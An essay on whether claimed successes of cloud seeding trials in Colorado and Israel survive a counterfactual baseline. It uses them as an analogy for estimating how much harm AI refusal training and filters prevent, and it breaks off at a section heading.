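# Do claimed safety successes survive a counterfactual baseline? Cloud seeding trials and AI safety measures compared

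## What it means to ask what would have happened anyway

Cloud seeding releases small particles, usually of silver iodide, into clouds to try to increase rain or snow, or reduce hail. Researchers at General Electric demonstrated it in the 1940s, and governments, farmers and ski resorts have paid for it ever since. According to GAO's *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, nine US states had active programmes in 2024, and estimates of the extra precipitation ranged from 0 to 20 per cent. Critics ask, in the words of Scientific American's *Can We Control the Weather?*, "Would that seeded cloud have rained anyway?" A similar question applies to AI safety. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them, then point to the harm that did not happen, but some of that harm would not have happened even without the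 refusals and filters.

The magazine's reporter put the objection to Jonathan Jennings, a meteorologist who ran seeding flights in West Texas. Jennings had seen specks of rain appear in a few grey patches on the radar and sent up the aircraft, and within minutes of their arrival the specks grew into a long line of storms. He replied that the forecast for the town of Sonora had been for no rain, and the town got an inch and a half. This is the right kind of answer because it uses the forecast as a counterfactual baseline, meaning what would have happened to the same clouds without seeding. But rain was already showing on his radar before the aircraft left, which suggests that the forecast would have been wrong even without seeding. A perfect forecast would settle the matter, according to *Evaluation Requirements for Weather Modification*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2003 report, the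 main American assessment of the field. But it would require a complete physical model of the clouds and instruments accurate enough to set the model's starting conditions, and meteorologists had neither.

### How seeding works

Water droplets in a cloud can stay liquid well below 0 °C. Physicists call such water supercooled. To freeze, a droplet generally needs a particle to freeze around, and at temperatures only a little below zero few natural particles will do. Silver iodide will, because its crystal structure resembles that of ice. Once a crystal has formed it grows at the expense of the droplets around it: air that is too dry to keep a liquid droplet from evaporating can still be moist enough to deposit vapour on ice. The crystal gets heavier, collides with others, and falls as snow, or as rain if it melts on the way down. Operators deliver the silver iodide from flares on aircraft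 or from burners on the ground upwind. (Some programmes use salt particles in warmer clouds, to make droplets merge instead of freeze.)

The first link in this chain is about as certain as anything in the subject. In *Repurposing weather modification for cloud research showcased by ice crystal growth*, Ramelli, Henneberger and colleagues (2024) flew a drone with a burning flare through winter cloud over the Swiss Plateau at −5.2 °C. Instruments two to three kilometres downwind recorded no ice crystals before the plume arrived, up to 2,000 per litre while it passed, and none again afterwards. The cloud was steady enough for the minutes before and after the plume to serve as a good baseline.

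The National Research Council's *Critical Issues in Weather Modification Research* (2003) notes that the clouds seeded in the General Electric demonstrations held so little water that the amount would have been insignificant even if every drop had reached the ground. Useful precipitation requires deep clouds, rising air and a continuing supply of moisture. Clouds also rain or snow on their own under these conditions, so the clouds worth seeding are largely the ones that might have produced some precipitation anyway.

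### Two outcomes, one of them unseen

Tho, Chambers and Welsh (2026), in *Bias-Adjusted Attribution Estimation for Rainfall Enhancement Trials*, write the effect at a given rain gauge on a given day as

A = y − R

where y is the rain the gauge recorded and R is the natural rain it would have recorded without the intervention. Adding up A over all gauges and days, and dividing by the sum of R, gives the effect as a percentage of natural rain. Nobody ever observes R for a treated gauge. It has to come from somewhere else, usually from a control, meaning untreated cases that stand in for the missing outcome.

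How impressive a result sounds also depends on whether the increase is given as an amount or a percentage. In an example from GAO, seeding adds 0.2 inches of precipitation to each of two storms. This is a 200 per cent increase for the storm that would have produced 0.1 inches without seeding, and a 20 per cent increase for the one that would have produced 1.0 inches.

The easiest way to get the baseline wrong is to let the operator choose which clouds to seed. Suppose eight storms cross a valley and seeding has no effect. The operator checks the radar and sensibly seeds the four storms that look most promising.

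| Storm | Radar beforehand | Rain if left alone (mm) | Rain if seeded (mm) | Operator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | strong | 14 | 14 | seed |
| B | strong | 11 | 11 | seed |
| C | strong | 9 | 9 | seed |
| D | strong | 6 | 6 | seed |
| E | weak | 5 | 5 | leave |
| F | weak | 3 | 3 | leave |
| G | weak | 2 | 2 | leave |
| H | weak | 0 | 0 | leave |

The seeded storms average 10 mm of rain and the others 2.5 mm. An honest operator with accurate gauges could report that seeded storms gave four times as much rain, even though the true effect is zero in every row. For a real storm, one of the two rainfall columns is always blank, so nobody can check. This problem is especially hard to overcome in commercial seeding. The National Research Council recounts that early sponsors were confident that seeding worked and required operators to seed at every opportunity, which left no suitable unseeded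 clouds for comparison.

### What a random draw fixes, and what it leaves

In a randomised trial, chance decides which cases get the treatment. If four of the eight storms are drawn at random for seeding, there are 70 possible draws. Averaged over all of them, the difference between seeded and unseeded storms is exactly zero, which is the right answer. The operator's ability to spot a good storm no longer affects the result.

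Somebody still has to judge which days are worth including, and must do so before the random draw. *The 2005 Neyman Lecture* (2008) describes a Swiss hail trial in which the organisers first decided whether conditions qualified the next day as an experimental day, and only then chose at random whether to seed it.

A random draw does not guarantee that the two groups will be alike in any single trial. If the hat gives storms A, B, D and E, the seeded storms average 9 mm against 3.5 mm for the rest, and the gap of 5.5 mm is due entirely to chance imbalance, because seeding has still done nothing. Since the draw was random, one can work out how often it produces a gap at least that large. Of the 70 possible draws, 5 favour the seeded storms by 5.5 mm or more, a fraction of about 0.07. That fraction is the p value, the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the treatment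 had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p value is below 0.05, so this one would narrowly miss. A p value of 0.07 is often misread as a 7 per cent chance that seeding is useless.

A low p value also means much less if the analyst searched for it. Someone who tests a useless treatment on twenty separate subsets of the data has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one p value under 0.05. The National Academies chapter describes a similar habit in seeding research, where investigators picked out, after the fact, the measurements that seemed to go with a useful effect, then proposed a mechanism to explain them. It reports that later experiments did not confirm the mechanisms.

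Halving the imbalance takes four times as many storms. For storms as variable as the eight in the table, a trial would need roughly 900 seeded and 900 unseeded cases to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10 per cent increase. Researchers have therefore put much of their ingenuity into removing natural variation by other means. For instance, the double ratio that Israeli researchers used adjusts for rain in a place the seeding cannot reach.

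*Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does* makes a respectable argument that people overrate randomisation, and it favours deliberately balancing the groups on whatever the experimenter can observe. This seems to me insufficient for clouds.

Much of what makes one storm wetter than another can't be seen beforehand. Supercooled water is the most important ingredient, but GAO notes that it is difficult to image with radar, and researchers can't balance two groups of storms on a quantity they can't measure.

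A p value doesn't measure the size of an effect, so researchers also report a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. If a trial were repeated many times, 95 per cent of its 95 per cent intervals would contain the true effect. A trial in Oman from 2013 to 2018 used electrically charged wires on mountain ridges instead of silver iodide. On each of 488 days, a randomised schedule switched on half of the devices, and the analysts compared rainfall at gauges downwind of a working device with rainfall at gauges downwind only of idle ones. Tho and colleagues estimate that the devices added 6.68 per cent to natural rain, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.21 to 12.88 per cent and a p value of 0.0026.

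Chance imbalance is a poor explanation for that result, but the size of the effect is less certain. An earlier method, applied to the same readings, gave 12.52 per cent, nearly double. The two methods differ only in how they correct for converting rainfall from a logarithmic scale back to millimetres. When Tho and colleagues simulated trials with a known effect, the earlier method's 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect 22.6 per cent of the time, against 96 per cent for their own. An interval accounts for chance, but not for errors in the rest of the calculation. Both methods also use only gauges that recorded some rain, so neither would detect a change in whether a gauge recorded any rain at all.

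### Making rain and moving it

A correct comparison can show that seeding increased rain on the target without showing that it increased rain overall. The extra rain might otherwise have fallen ten minutes later, or on the next valley. Farmers outside seeded areas have long suspected this, and the National Research Council uses the phrase "robbing Peter to pay Paul".

An American project that began in 1951 illustrates displacement in time. Spraying water into tropical clouds brought on rain sooner, but later analysis suggested that total rainfall may have decreased, because the early rain left the cloud less time to build up water. Measurements of only the first part of the storm would have made the spraying look successful. Displacement in space is harder to detect. In Project Whitetop, a randomised trial in Missouri, rain appeared to decrease just downwind of the seeding line and to increase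 further on. In the Swiss hail trial, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott concentrated on an apparent effect in Zurich, across the Alps from the seeding in Ticino, on days with southerly upper winds. There were 53 such days with seeding and 38 without, and a pattern confined to one wind direction and one part of the afternoon could also be due to chance.

Displacement distorts the comparison more when the control area is next to the target. If seeding moves 5 mm of precipitation from the control area to the target, the difference between them grows by 10 mm, while the region as a whole gains nothing. According to GAO, studies of effects outside the target disagree even on whether precipitation rises or falls. Gauges are also sparser there.

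### The verdict of 2003

The National Research Council concluded in 2003 that there was "still no convincing scientific proof of the efficacy of intentional weather modification efforts". The committee accepted that seeding changes clouds, and saw strong suggestions of a positive effect in winter clouds over mountains, but said nobody could reliably link those changes to rain, snow or hail on the ground. At the time, at least 66 operational programmes were running in the United States, while annual American research funding had dropped from a peak of $20 million to under $500,000.

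The seeding community objected to the report. Cotton, Marler and colleagues (2004), replying for the Weather Modification Association, called it "very disappointing" and thought it far too brief on winter mountain seeding. Roland List, a physicist who had resigned from the committee, attacked the executive summary, including its statement that every assessment since 1964 had found proof lacking. The report's own history gives the critics some support, since it records that a 1966 Academy panel found about 12 per cent more runoff from four winter seeding operations on the west coast. But those operations were not randomized, so the finding does little to answer the committee's complaint.

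Opinion has since shifted somewhat. Roelof Bruintjes, who sat on the committee, told Scientific American about a decade later that there was strong evidence for increases of 10 to 15 per cent under certain conditions. By 2024, according to GAO, scientists understood the chain of events in winter mountain clouds reasonably well, but it was still difficult to determine how much precipitation to expect without seeding.

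### The same question about AI

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned from an enormous collection of documents to predict the next piece of text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Developers then train it to follow instructions and usually add refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. A model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse is called a helpful-only model. The estimated effect of refusal training depends heavily on whether the base model or the helpful-only model is used as the control. Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before training starts. A deployed filter is a separate classifier that blocks harmful inputs or outputs while people are using the model.

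For AI safety measures, the parallel question is how much harm each one prevents that would otherwise have happened. Counting refused requests doesn't answer it, because some of those requests would have come to nothing, just as some of the rain from seeded clouds would have fallen anyway. Experimenters do have one great advantage over meteorologists, because they can give the same prompt to models with and without the measure as often as they like, while a storm happens only once. But they can't rerun what a person does after a refusal, which may be to give up, rephrase the request or take it to another company's model. The analogy between the two fields therefore needs testing, and it could fail in at least one way, because people, unlike clouds, can learn to get around the measure.

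## Colorado: a large randomised success that did not repeat

In 1960 Lewis Grant of Colorado State University began testing cloud seeding on Chalk Mountain, across the highway from the Climax Mine in the Colorado Rockies. According to Colorado Central Magazine, the National Science Foundation provided most of the money. In 1973 a National Academy of Sciences panel wrote that the Climax experiments had shown snowfall could be "substantially increased and on a determinate basis". Six years later the experiments' own statistician reported that at least part of the increase was a false positive. By then a much larger trial based on Climax had failed to find the overall increase its planners expected.

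### One class of storm

For each 24-hour period of the winter, researchers decided at random whether to release silver iodide from burners on the ground. The first experiment, Climax I, ran from 1960 to 1965, and the second, Climax II, ran from 1966 to 1970. *Wintertime Orographic Cloud Seeding* (Rauber, Geerts and colleagues, 2019) classes Climax I as exploratory, meaning that the researchers considered several hypotheses, and Climax II as confirmatory, meaning that they stated the expected effect in advance.

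The experimenters grouped storms by the temperature at the height where air pressure falls to 500 millibars, roughly five and a half kilometres up. On days when it was warmer than about −20 °C there, they credited seeding in Climax I with 50 to 100 per cent more snow. On colder days they found slightly less snow with seeding than without.

The experimenters had a physical reason for choosing that dividing line. Natural particles that start ice crystals are scarce in clouds warmer than −20 °C and more plentiful in colder ones, so seeding should help mainly when the cloud top is fairly warm. Nobody routinely measured cloud tops, and the experimenters assumed the tops were near the 500-millibar level. The report that seemed to confirm the shortage of natural ice came out in 1968, three years after Climax I ended.

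It is reasonable to test a subgroup found in one trial in the next, and Climax II appeared to confirm the Climax I finding, with nearly identical results. A separate experiment at Wolf Creek Pass in southwest Colorado, which seeded three randomly chosen winters and left three unseeded, also appeared to confirm it. But if the three seeded winters were drawn from six, there were only 20 possible draws, so even a perfect result could not give a p value below 0.05.

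Other findings seemed to support the main result. On unseeded days, snowfall dropped sharply as the 500-millibar temperature rose above −20 °C, as one would expect if warm clouds lacked ice. On seeded days it did not drop, and the snow lasted longer without falling harder. However, these findings came from the same days as the main result, so if the unseeded warm days happened to have weak storms, each pattern could appear even if silver iodide had no effect. *A Review of Cloud Seeding Experiments to Enhance Precipitation* (Bruintjes, 1999) describes Climax as a "black box" trial because it mainly measured snow on the ground rather than the steps that were supposed to produce it.

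### Snow where the seeding could not reach

A simple check overturned the Climax result. If silver iodide caused the extra snow, the increase should be concentrated around the target, but if the seeded days happened to have bigger storms, gauges far away should show an increase as well.

Meteorologists at Colorado State ran this comparison in the late 1970s, using every available hourly station in Colorado. For each station, they divided average precipitation on seeded days by average precipitation on unseeded days, and mapped the ratios over the western half of the state. Mielke (1979), in *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification*, reports that in some classes, including the warm one, the increase at Climax was part of a region-wide pattern. He concluded that natural differences between the seeded and unseeded days had produced at least part of the published effect.

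Suppose, for example, that gauges in the target area average 60 per cent more snow on seeded days than on unseeded days, and gauges beyond the reach of the seeding average 50 per cent more. The double ratio is 1.60 divided by 1.50, or about 1.07, so the estimated effect of seeding falls from 60 per cent to about 7 per cent.

Winter storms in Colorado generally arrive from the west, so much of the mapped area lay upwind of Climax. A few burners could hardly have increased the snow in that upwind area. Seeding might in principle have raised snowfall across a wide region, and the meteorologists were planning a study of such distant effects when they drew the maps.

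Paul Mielke was the statistician of the Climax experiments and had co-written the papers that announced their success, so his statement carries more weight than the same statement from an opponent. He retreated only partly, since he wrote "at least part" and went on looking for a seeding effect in the rest. His colleagues tried to separate out the heavy regional storms with more elaborate weather classes, but this left so few days in each class that they had to pool the two experiments. By pooling them, they gave up the main attraction of the Climax evidence, which was that one trial had repeated the other.

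### Bad luck or bad records

Chance imbalance is a strained explanation for Climax II because it explains one lucky result more easily than two. If a useless treatment has a 1 in 20 chance of looking effective in a given class of storm, it has a 1 in 400 chance of doing so in the same class in two independent trials.

Art Rangno, a forecaster on the later trial, offered another explanation. He and Peter Hobbs, a cloud physicist at the University of Washington, spent years reanalysing the Colorado experiments. *A reevaluation of the climax cloud seeding experiments using NOAA published data* (1987) used the government's weather records. According to Rangno, the Climax II data contained many errors that mainly favoured seeded days in the warm class, and the apparent success vanished once they were corrected. This would be compatible with Mielke's maps, because a big storm wrongly listed under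 a seeded day would make seeded days look snowier all over western Colorado.

Rangno and Hobbs (1993), in *Further Analyses of the Climax Cloud-Seeding Experiments*, went further and criticised almost every part of the design. Their most damaging finding was that the Climax I experimenters chose their control stations halfway through, when they already had half of the results. Someone choosing stations at that point can unintentionally pick those that make seeding look effective so far. The second half was a fairer test because its results could not have influenced the choice, and Rangno and Hobbs found no effect in that half.

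They also reported that the experimenters' faulty randomisation gave a misleading picture of how snowfall and cloud tops varied with temperature on unseeded days. The way the experimenters assigned upper-air readings to each day favoured large weather systems, whose tops rose far above the 500-millibar level, over the low mountain clouds they wanted to seed. By this time the largest claimed effect was for storms with southwest winds. Rangno and Hobbs calculated where the silver iodide would have drifted on such days and found it unlikely to have affected snowfall at Climax.

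Rangno is a combative party to this dispute. In his retrospective he writes that scientists, himself included, were too ready to believe the Colorado results, and that none of the seeding successes he reanalysed was what had been claimed. The two sides also disagree about how the experimenters came to check their work. Rangno says they checked it after he announced his own reanalysis in a newspaper in 1975, whereas Mielke says the maps came out of planning for new research.

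Rauber and colleagues, reviewing the subject decades later, side with the critics and call the statistics from Climax and Wolf Creek Pass unreliable. Seven of the eight papers they cite for this judgement are by Rangno, Hobbs or both, so it is less independent than it looks. In the eighth, *Climax Again* (1995), the statistician Gabriel tried to separate objections to the validity of the results from objections to their interpretation, so that the experimenters could answer them. Mielke's maps are enough to discredit a 50 to 100 per cent increase even without Rangno's work, but the case for no effect at all depends much more heavily on Rangno and Hobbs.

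### The trial built on Climax

None of this was known when the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency responsible for much of the West's water supply, planned the Colorado River Basin Pilot Project. In 1968, while Climax II was still running, the Bureau paid Colorado State and its consultants $468,000 for the design. Seeding began in December 1970 over a 1,300-square-mile target area in the San Juan Mountains, according to *Demonstrating Water Augmentation by Cloud Seeding in the Colorado River Basin* (1974).

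Forecasters declared an experimental day when they expected precipitation, cloud temperatures and winds to fall within a narrow "window" over the next 24 hours. A random draw then decided whether to seed. An independent contractor measured the snow without knowing which days had been seeded. The plan called for 160 days in four winters, but suitable days were scarcer than expected and the project had only 119 by then. A fifth winter brought the total to 71 seeded and 76 unseeded days.

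The planners hoped for about 15 per cent more snow on seeded days, and possibly 30 per cent. The project found no sizable overall increase.

For storms as variable as the eight in the earlier table, a trial of 147 days would almost certainly detect a true increase of 50 per cent, but would have only about a one in five chance of detecting an increase of 15 per cent. The Pilot Project is therefore good evidence against an effect as large as the one claimed at Climax, but weak evidence against the modest effect its planners expected.

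The Bureau blamed much of the failure on execution. Silver iodide sometimes lingered in the valleys and drifted into the clouds the next day, so some of it reached clouds on "unseeded" days and contaminated the control. On some seeded days the silver iodide never reached the clouds, and on others strong winds carried its effect over the crest and out of the target area. Forecasts also failed, or held for only part of the 24 hours.

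Such faults can hide a real effect. Suppose seeding adds 30 per cent to snowfall, but misses the clouds on a third of seeded days and contaminates a third of unseeded ones. Snowfall then averages 20 per cent above its natural level on seeded days and 10 per cent on unseeded days, so the measured increase is only 9 per cent. Heimbach and Super (1996), in *Simulating the Influence of Type II Error*, simulated winter trials to explore whether variable cloud water and poor targeting could explain why so many real trials had been inconclusive.

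Rangno's explanation is that the clouds did not need seeding. He reports that research aircraft flying late in the project found far more natural ice in warm-topped clouds than the 1968 report had suggested. If so, better burners and forecasts would not have helped much.

The two explanations predict different results for days when the seeding went as planned. The Bureau identified a set of experimental days free of the known faults, and on these it found substantial increases. Analysts who divided the days into six-hour periods also found encouraging results in some conditions. Mielke agreed that these results supported the idea behind Climax, but he doubted whether operators could seed the good periods without also affecting the bad ones, and he called for urgent replication. He was right to be cautious, because the analysts had again found the favourable subgroup after the trial ended.

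### Why lucky subgroups look spectacular

Randomisation makes seeded and unseeded days comparable only on average, so in a single experiment the two groups may differ by chance. Dividing the days into classes by temperature, wind or stability creates more chances for such a difference to look like an effect of seeding.

It also makes the false effects bigger. Averages over a few storms vary widely, so in a small class only a very large increase can reach statistical significance. The figures below assume that storms vary as much as those in the earlier table and that equal numbers are seeded and unseeded. They use the usual two-sided test.

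| Storms in each group | Smallest measured increase with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 900 | about 7% |
| 300 | about 12% |
| 75 | about 24% |
| 18 | about 50% |

If the true increase were 10 per cent, an estimate from a class with 18 storms in each group could be statistically significant only if it were about five times too large. The size of a claimed 50 to 100 per cent increase in one class of storm should therefore have aroused suspicion. Rangno adds that few readers noticed how small the samples in the warm class were. A double ratio, as used in the Israeli trials, can reduce the size an estimate must reach to be significant, but it does not limit the number of classes an analyst can try.

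A subgroup effect found after a trial ends can still be real. Rauber and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Australia's Snowy Mountains from 2005 to 2009 that found a positive but non-significant effect over 107 experimental periods. When the researchers looked only at periods in which the burners had run for more than 45 hours in total, they found 14 per cent more precipitation, with p values of 0.08 in the main target and 0.03 in the wider area. They then tightened the rules for starting a period, to avoid the light winds and light precipitation that had weakened the first trial. A new trial under these rules, from 2010 to 2013, showed increases of 12 to 16 per cent in its two target areas, with p values of 0.06 and 0.03.

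## Israel: two successful trials, decades of seeding and a trial that ended it

In the 1979 discussion where Mielke conceded the problem at Climax, another contributor described the Israeli seeding experiments as "regarded as confirmed". For years they were the best evidence that seeding could increase rainfall. Two randomised trials had reported gains of 15 and 13 per cent, and based on these results Israel seeded its northern clouds from 1975 to 2013. It then ran a new randomised trial in the north, which estimated the gain at 1.8 per cent with a wide margin of error, and the seeding stopped.

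### Israel 1: two areas, one draw a day

Israel 1 ran from February 1961 to April 1967 and covered 364 experimental days. It used a crossover design with two target areas, one in the north of the country and one in the centre, separated by a neutral zone. Each day the experimenters randomly chose one area to seed and used the other as the control.

The analysis compares each area with itself, on days when it was the target and days when it was not, and then combines the two comparisons. The figures here are invented:

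| Average rain (mm) | Days with north seeded | Days with centre seeded |
|---|---|---|
| North | 12 | 10 |
| Centre | 10 | 11 |

The north gets 12/10 = 1.20 times as much rain on its seeded days as on its unseeded days, and the centre gets 11/10 = 1.10 times as much. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.32, which includes the seeding effect twice, once for each area, so the analyst takes the square root and gets 1.15, an increase of 15 per cent.

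Now suppose that bigger storms happened to double the rain in both areas on the days when the north was the target. The first column becomes 24 and 20. The north's ratio rises to 2.40, the centre's falls to 0.55, and the product is still 1.32. A crossover design therefore cancels any luck that makes storms bigger or smaller across the whole country, but not luck in where they drop their rain. If the storms on the north's seeded days happen to drop more of their rain in the north, the difference will look like an effect of silver iodide.

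The real result of Israel 1 was also an increase of 15 per cent (p = 0.009). *The Israel 4 Cloud Seeding Experiment* (Benjamini, Givati and colleagues, 2023) reports that the largest estimate was 22 per cent, for the part of the northern area stretching inland from near the coast.

### Israel 2: one trial, two answers

The experimenters designed Israel 2 to confirm Israel 1. It covered 388 days between 1969 and 1975 and again had a northern and a southern target, with a daily draw to decide which one to seed. They extended the northern target east over the land that drains into Lake Kinneret (the Sea of Galilee), a major source of Israel's water.

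*Possible influence of desert dust on seedability of clouds in Israel* (Rosenfeld and Farbstein, 1992) reports that the new design allowed a separate evaluation of the north. This required a different control, so the analysts used rain on the coastal strip, upwind of the line where the aircraft released silver iodide. The double ratio of target to coast was 1.13, with a p value of 0.028. Abraham Gagin and Jehuda Neumann, who directed the experiments, published this as the final result in 1981, six years after Israel began seeding the north operationally.

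Nobody published an analysis of both targets together until 1990, when *The second Israeli rainfall stimulation experiment* (Gabriel and Rosenfeld) showed that the apparent gain in the north came with an equally strong apparent loss in the south. The southern figure was about 0.85. If the northern figure was about 1.15, the method that had produced the success of Israel 1 gives a combined figure of 0.99 (the square root of 1.15 × 0.85). By that method, the trial meant to confirm Israel 1 found no overall effect.

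Gabriel and Rosenfeld left three explanations open. Seeding might increase rain in the north and reduce it in the south. It might increase rain in the north, with the southern decrease due to chance. Or both differences might be due to chance. They broke the data down in various ways but could not determine which explanation was correct.

Rangno and Hobbs (1995), in *A New Look at the Israeli Cloud Seeding Experiments*, argued that the apparent effect was due to chance, using much the same evidence that had discredited Climax. On days when the draw assigned seeding to the north, rain was heavier over most of Israel and also over Lebanon and Jordan. The only sizeable exception was a small stretch of the northern coast, where the control stations were. Dividing by the control stations' unusually low ratio made the target look unusually wet. Rangno and Hobbs added that the experimenters selected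 those stations after the trial had begun, and that virtually no other choice of stations gives a statistically significant effect.

In *Reassessment of rain enhancement experiments and operations in Israel including synoptic considerations*, Levin, Halfon and Alpert (2010) looked for a weather explanation for the pattern. They closely reproduced the original result, with a double ratio of 1.12, but found that deep low-pressure systems had affected 41 per cent of the seeded days and only 28 per cent of the unseeded ones. Winds about 1.5 kilometres up averaged 19.2 metres per second on seeded days and 15.9 on unseeded days. Strong westerly winds carry rain clouds from the coast into the hills, so they raise rainfall in the target area relative to the control area with or without silver iodide.

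Levin and colleagues then grouped the days by whether the aircraft had been assigned to the north and computed a double ratio for central Israel, dividing the inland ratio by the coastal one.

| Rain on north-seeded days ÷ rain on other days | Inland | Coast | Double ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Israel | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Central Israel | 1.30 | 1.13 | 1.15 |

The centre shows the same apparent effect as the north, on days when nobody was seeding the centre. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because aircraft were seeding off the central coast on the other days. But that seeding could have produced the 1.15 only by reducing inland rain, since an increase would have lowered the figure.

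### The defence

Ben-Zvi, Rosenfeld and Givati (2011) replied in *Comment on "Reassessment of rain experiments and operations in Israel"*. They accepted that the random draw had given the north more favourable weather, but said earlier work had estimated that this bias explained less than half of the northern effect. They also complained that the critics had ignored Israel 1. The critics' own use of a crossover design for Israel 2 implied that such a design protects against lucky weather. If it does, lucky weather could not explain Israel 1's crossover result, which had a p value of 0.009.

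Levin, Halfon and Alpert (2011), in *Reply to comment by Ben-Zvi, A., D. Rosenfeld and A. Givati*, pointed out that anyone who attributes about 5 points of the northern gain in Israel 2 to weather and the other 8 to seeding must treat the south the same way. Weather would then account for about 6 points of the 15 per cent loss there, and seeding would have reduced rainfall by the remaining 9 points. A third trial, Israel 3, ran in the south from 1975 to 1995 and found no benefit from seeding. According to Levin and colleagues, it found no harm either, because its double ratio was about 1.00.

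Rosenfeld and Farbstein attributed the failure in the south, which is nearer the desert, to dust. Dust can start ice crystals just as silver iodide does, so clouds full of dust don't need seeding. When they sorted the days of Israel 2 by whether observers had reported dust haze, they found an increase of 26 per cent in the north on the 202 days without dust and none on the 182 days with it. In the south, too, the results were better on dust-free days, by 16 per cent. The idea is plausible, but they found this pattern after the trial had ended, and the explanation depends on the northern gain being real.

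The dust theory is also hard to reconcile with the results of Israel 1. Levin and colleagues say that most of that trial's statistical significance came from the central area, where dust should have made seeding useless. Other analysts, including Grant and Mielke of the Climax experiments, had found still more significant increases on the far side of the Jordan, well beyond the target. Rangno and Hobbs found apparent increases in the neutral zone, and on the coast only a few kilometres downwind of the aircraft, where the silver iodide would hardly have had time to work.

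The critics have the stronger case on Israel 2. Israel 1 is harder to dismiss because its analysis followed the crossover design and its p value was low, but nobody can now check that analysis. A later team asked for the original data and learned that it was on old computer tapes that were difficult or impossible to read.

### A new trial with sealed envelopes

By the 2000s the Israel Water Authority had reasons to test cloud seeding again. Successive studies of the operational years had estimated smaller and smaller effects, eventually reaching zero. From 2006 the country was also building desalination plants, so officials could compare the price of seeded water with that of desalinated water. Freud and colleagues (2015) write in *Cloud microphysical background for the Israel-4 cloud seeding experiment* that a lack of physical evidence for what had caused the gains in the north had undermined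 confidence in the statistics.

The physical evidence gathered beforehand was mostly encouraging. Research aircraft made 27 flights and often found high concentrations of supercooled water over the target, and chemists found extra silver in rain that fell there. But Levin had reported in the 1990s that Israeli clouds often held more than 100 ice crystals per litre at temperatures as high as −10 °C, over ten times the number Gagin had given. Seeding adds ice crystals, so it would have little effect on clouds that already held that many.

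Israel 4 began in late 2013. Its purpose was to test seeding as the operators actually practised it, from aircraft and from 16 burners on the ground, over the basin that feeds the lake. A day qualified only if the wind would carry silver iodide to the target, the cloud tops were cold enough, and a weather model forecast at least 2 millimetres of rain. The staff then watched satellite and radar images for suitable clouds, and checked that an aircraft and safe airspace were available. Once everything was in place they declared the day part of the experiment, and only then opened the next in a stack of sealed envelopes, which told them whether to seed. (If suitable weather arrived late in the day, they counted that day and the next as a single unit.)

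Because the staff declared each day before opening its envelope, their eye for a promising storm could not influence which days got silver iodide.

The statisticians also kept the two groups about equal in size. Of every 14 envelopes for single days, exactly 7 contained an instruction to seed. They didn't tell the staff this, since anyone who knew it and kept count could predict the last envelope in each batch, and might then hesitate to declare a doubtful day.

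Benjamini and colleagues analysed the trial by intention to treat, meaning that they counted a unit as seeded if its envelope assigned it to seeding, whether or not it was then seeded. On one day assigned to seeding, the burners ran but the aircraft never took off because conditions were too poor, and almost no rain fell. Leaving that day out would have made the seeded days look wetter by comparison, because similar days stay in the unseeded data, where nobody has to decide whether a flight is worthwhile. With 103 seeded units, dropping this one would have raised their average rainfall by about 1 per cent, which isn't trivial next to a final estimate of 1.8 per cent.

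If operators often fail to deliver the silver iodide, an intention-to-treat estimate will be lower than the effect on clouds that received it. The lower figure is still the relevant one for a government deciding whether to pay for the operation, because it includes those failures.

### A forecast as the control variate

The most original part of Israel 4 was its control variate. The planners at first intended to use coastal rainfall, which had caused most of the problems in Israel 2, but they replaced it with the rainfall that a weather model predicted for the target area. The model did not include silver iodide, so its prediction estimates the counterfactual baseline, and the team could compute this estimate for every rain gauge.

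The forecast was too low by about 12 per cent, but this doesn't matter here because the same error affects seeded and unseeded days and cancels when one is divided by the other. The forecast does need to follow daily changes in rainfall closely. On unseeded days its correlation with measured rain in the target was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. For coastal rain the correlation during the trial was 0.65.

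A control variate leaves a share of the natural variation unexplained, roughly one minus the square of the correlation. That share is 58 per cent for coastal rain and 28 per cent for the forecast, so using the forecast instead roughly halves the unexplained variation. This improves the trial's precision about as much as doubling the number of days.

The analysts switched the forecasting model they used as a control during the experiment, and reran the new model for all the earlier days. The critics accuse the analysts' predecessors of changing their control too. But the analysts chose the new model because it tracked rainfall better on unseeded days, and a choice based only on those days has no obvious way of favouring seeding.

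### From 19 per cent to 2

After seven winters the trial had 206 units, half of them seeded. These are the averages for the main target area:

| Average per unit | Seeded | Unseeded | Seeded ÷ unseeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rain (mm) | 15.77 | 13.27 | 1.188 |
| Forecast rain (mm) | 11.90 | 10.21 | 1.166 |

The first row shows that seeded units had 19 per cent more rain in a properly randomised trial, a larger increase than Israel 1 or Israel 2 had reported for a whole target area. The second row explains most of that increase. The weather model, which did not use the seeding assignments, predicted 17 per cent more rain on the seeded units anyway, because the random draw had again assigned wetter days to seeding.

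The double ratio is 1.188 divided by 1.166, or about 1.02. The seeded units had 2.50 mm more rain than the unseeded ones. Natural differences account for about 2.20 mm of that, which leaves about 0.30 mm for the silver iodide. The published estimate, calculated from unrounded figures, is an increase of 1.8 per cent.

Benjamini and colleagues used a randomisation test to find out how easily chance could produce such a figure. The idea is the same as counting the 70 possible draws from eight storms, but 206 units allow far too many draws to count, so a computer redrew the random assignments 10,000 times under the rules of the real trial. It calculated the double ratio for each draw from the rain that had actually fallen. The simulation also reproduced a clerical error, in which duplicate envelopes had led the staff to use four of the random assignments twice. About 40 per cent of the simulated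 draws gave a larger double ratio than the real one, so the p value was 0.40. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 11 per cent to a gain of 16 per cent.

The trial was planned to run for eight winters. Before the last one, the committee in charge asked whether another year could change the result. A p value of 0.05 would have required a final estimate of at least a 11.3 per cent increase in rain. The estimate after seven winters was 1.8 per cent, so seeding would have had to roughly double the rain in the eighth. Benjamini and colleagues calculate that even if the true effect were 25 per cent, the chance of a significant result was about 0.003. The committee recommended stopping the trial.

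Rosenfeld and Givati, who had defended the earlier successes against Levin, co-wrote the paper reporting this result. That is to their credit, and it makes the outcome hard to blame on hostile analysts.

### How many winters a smaller effect would need

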